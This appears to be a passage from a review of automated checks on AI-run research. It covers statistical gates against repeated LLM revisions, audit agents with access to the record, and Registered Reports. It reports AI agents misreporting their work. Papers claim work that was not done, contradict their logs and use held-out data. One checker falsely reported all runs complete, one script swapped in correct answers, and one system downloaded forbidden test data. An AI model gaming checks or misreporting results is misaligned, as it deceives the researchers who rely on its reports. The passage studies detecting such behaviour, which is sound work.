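Even so, confirmed claims replicated about four times as often as withheld ones. This is the study's best evidence that the gates sort real scientific claims usefully. It would be stronger if the researchers had also run a simple significance filter on these 289 plans for comparison, because claims that passed such a filter would also replicate more often than claims that failed it.

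### Repeated attempts to pass

When CONFIRM withholds a claim, an LLM may propose revisions. A fixed program rejects any revision that changes the question, the predictor, the expected direction, the datasets or the pass marks, or that drops an existing adjustment. CONFIRM tests each remaining revision against a threshold based on the original number of tests plus every revision tried so far. If a claim began with one test and the LLM has tried 15 revisions, the threshold is 0.05/16, or about 0.003. At the end, CONFIRM rechecks any revision that passed, using the final count.

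Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 215 withheld claims and three rounds in which to revise them, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | LLM calls | Revisions that passed on the search data | Share of those tested that also passed on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the claim failed | 765 | 49 | 7% |
| The model's own critique | 1,301 | 54 | 9% |
| The gate that failed, and what must not change | 653 | 70 | 17% |

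Telling the model which gate had failed produced more successful revisions from fewer calls. However, 83% of the successful revisions that were tested on held-out data failed. A revision that passes on the search data therefore needs its own test on new people, and CONFIRM labels it exploratory until that test is done.

The researchers also tested whether an LLM could get negative controls past the gates through repeated revision. They gave it all 150 controls, the diagnosis for each, and ten rounds with up to ten revisions per round. None of the 10,716 revised analyses passed.

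This result is close to what a simple calculation would predict. If every revision were noise and the thresholds stayed at 0.05, about seven of the 10,716 would pass in both cohorts in the predicted direction. With the correction for repeated attempts, the expected number is below one. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the correction holds up over many attempts, and that an LLM with about 70 attempts per claim and a description of the obstacle did not find a way around the other gates. However, the LLM was tightly limited in what it could change, and it was not told to cheat.

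### Auditing another system's claims

CONFIRM can also review claims from an existing agent. The panel of LLM critics accepted 23% of the negative controls on its own. When Wei and colleagues also required CONFIRM-Full to accept each claim, the figure fell to zero. This was inevitable because CONFIRM-Full accepts none of the controls by itself.

The audit kept all 15 literature-supported claims that the panel had accepted, so adding the gates to this system lost none of them. CONFIRM's diagnoses also helped the agent revise its withheld claims. After revision, the share of its 280 drafts supported by held-out data rose from 5.7% to 8.9%, compared with 6.4% when the agent criticised its own work.

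This kind of audit requires the agent to fix and timestamp a plan before it sees the results. Ding and colleagues found in their survey that registering the main comparison in advance was one of the steps most often missing, so many current systems could not use this audit without changes.

### Defects in papers that AI agents write

Studies of complete AI-run research projects show how often problems reach the finished paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers in physics, chemistry and related fields. One author of each original paper, usually a scientist at a US national laboratory, proposed the direction and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The agents knew the rules in advance, including that every reported number must be traceable to a log.

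An LLM judge compared each of the 135 papers with its code and logs. It found at least one breach of the integrity rules in 114 of them:

| Defect | Papers affected (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not do | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |

One breach was enough to fail a paper, so the failures include papers with only one defect. GPT-6 Astra had 11 of its 15 papers pass, while six of the nine agents had none pass.

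The count depends on the judge, which also ran on GPT-6 Astra and may have been biased towards papers written by the same model. In a check on 52 papers, the judge's four separate readings gave the same integrity verdict 86.5% of the time. Scientists who read a sample of the papers agreed with the grading on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal, but this did not test the integrity verdicts directly.

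This study shows that agents need an outside check, but Lee and colleagues did not test one by comparing agents that had to pass it with agents that did not. These agents lack a check that compares the text with the code and the logs. Such a check would catch most of the defects in the table, which a permutation test or a correction for multiple testing would miss.

The agents' own checks were poor substitutes. The researchers inspected 64 runs by hand and found that the agents had been too lenient with their own work in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built a completion checker from the incomplete schedule, so the checker could not detect the missing setting and reported that all 41 runs had finished.

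### Checks that read the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies with code and data, posted them to a shared server and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. Agents can evidently find some of their own errors, but nobody knows how many they missed.

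One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees were LLMs that read only the text. When tested on 16 flawed drafts, the referees objected to the flaw in 11, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost useless for telling whether a draft had been corrected.

Reading the code worked better. When the referees were unavailable, the agent that edited the journal inspected the code of three submissions and found that none of it matched the claims. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

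The text-only criticisms were still useful as leads. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the stored data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Running the criticisms as code therefore lets a loop reject bad conclusions without also discarding the many sound ones that drew major criticisms.

These comparisons test particular checks. They do not show how many false findings the checks prevented across the 936 studies, because nobody assigned some laboratories to use them and others to go without. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work. However, the raters were two Gemini models reading only text, and the same study found that all 21 text-only judges it examined failed a basic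 test with scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from human ones. This pattern is consistent with the replication process helping, but the first laboratory may have differed in other ways.

Better checking of numbers did not stop researchers from misinterpreting them. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

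Other work also finds that reviewers need the records. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports newer figures from Luo and colleagues' audit of machine-written research, with 53.7% accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5% with the files behind it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Reporting only the winning model from a search leaves out information in the same way. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the study does not measure how much sound work the reviewers would have flagged.

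### Audit agents with access to the record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and code version in an organised record. Separate audit agents can search the record, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis.

The researchers tested the auditor on 50 claims from a project on classifying stars, after altering 25 of them to make the results look better. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the altered claims and penalises false alarms. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record but 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor missed most of the alterations when it had only the report.

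The organisation of the record also mattered. Auditors scored lower on the records of two other systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one case, a report had raised a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true number was in another file that the summary pointed to.

The team also ran a small trial with human reviewers, who had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four reviewers had the audit agent, and four had only the paper and the code:

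| | With the audit agent | Paper and code only |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per reviewer | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 14 of 33 | 1 of 21 |

The difference is large, but there were only eight reviewers, and the comparison group worked without AI tools. A reviewer with an ordinary coding assistant might have closed much of the gap, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit comes from DiscoveryAgent's records. The 19 unmatched reports from the audit group could be real errors that nobody planted, or false alarms.

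Both experiments test whether an auditor can detect misreporting. The planted errors changed the report's description of an analysis but not the analysis itself. An auditor could therefore score perfectly and still approve a confounded result that was accurately reported.

In two case studies, audits changed what the system went on to report. In the first, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein benchmark, despite instructions to avoid it. The researchers went back to the last clean checkpoint, tightened the sandbox and reran the later rounds. In the second, a genetics project, an audit weakened a claim that one class of genes contains unusually many possible drug targets. Well-studied genes have more recorded links to drugs, and only part of the finding remained after the audit adjusted for how well studied each gene was. But these are selected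 examples, and human experts directed the audits.

Queen and colleagues also report that the system tended to run many statistical tests and emphasise the results that passed strict filters, instead of presenting the work as exploratory. Keeping a good record does not prevent selective reporting unless someone counts the tests in it.

### What Registered Reports show

Human scientists have a longer record of fixing the rules in advance. A Registered Report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts before the results are known, so neither the researchers nor the journal can drop it because of an unwelcome result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. It found that 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports reported support for their first hypothesis.

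Other comparisons also show fewer positive results in preregistered papers, but the gaps are smaller. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two that combined Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. In one, 64% of preregistered papers had positive results, compared with 79% of others. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%.

These gaps do not measure how many false discoveries were avoided, because a positive result can be true. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were correct, studies with 80% power would confirm only 80% of them. A positive-result rate of 96% therefore strongly suggests that unfavourable results went unpublished or that researchers adjusted their analyses. It does not show how many of the published effects are false, since none would be if every hypothesis were true and journals had simply rejected the studies that failed to confirm them.

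Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists believe that the abilities it studies do not exist. If they are right, every significant result is a false positive. *Registered reports* examined experiments on extrasensory perception and moving objects with the mind. In papers that a journal had registered, 8.4% of the statistical tests were significant, compared with 28.4% in the others. The rate in the registered papers is close to the 5% that chance would produce, and the rate in the others is several times that.

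Even this comparison is indirect, because researchers chose whether to register. Those who did may have already been more careful, or may have picked hypotheses they thought less likely to succeed. Scheel and colleagues therefore describe reduced publication bias and fewer false positives as only a plausible explanation for their result.

Registered Reports also differ from most automated gates because the journal publishes failed results. CONFIRM withholds failed claims, so a reader who saw only its confirmed claims would see a positive rate of 100%, higher than in the ordinary psychology literature. The share of positive results therefore cannot show whether this kind of gate works. The evidence from Registered Reports is more relevant to whether the system fixes its analysis in advance and publishes its failures alongside its successes.
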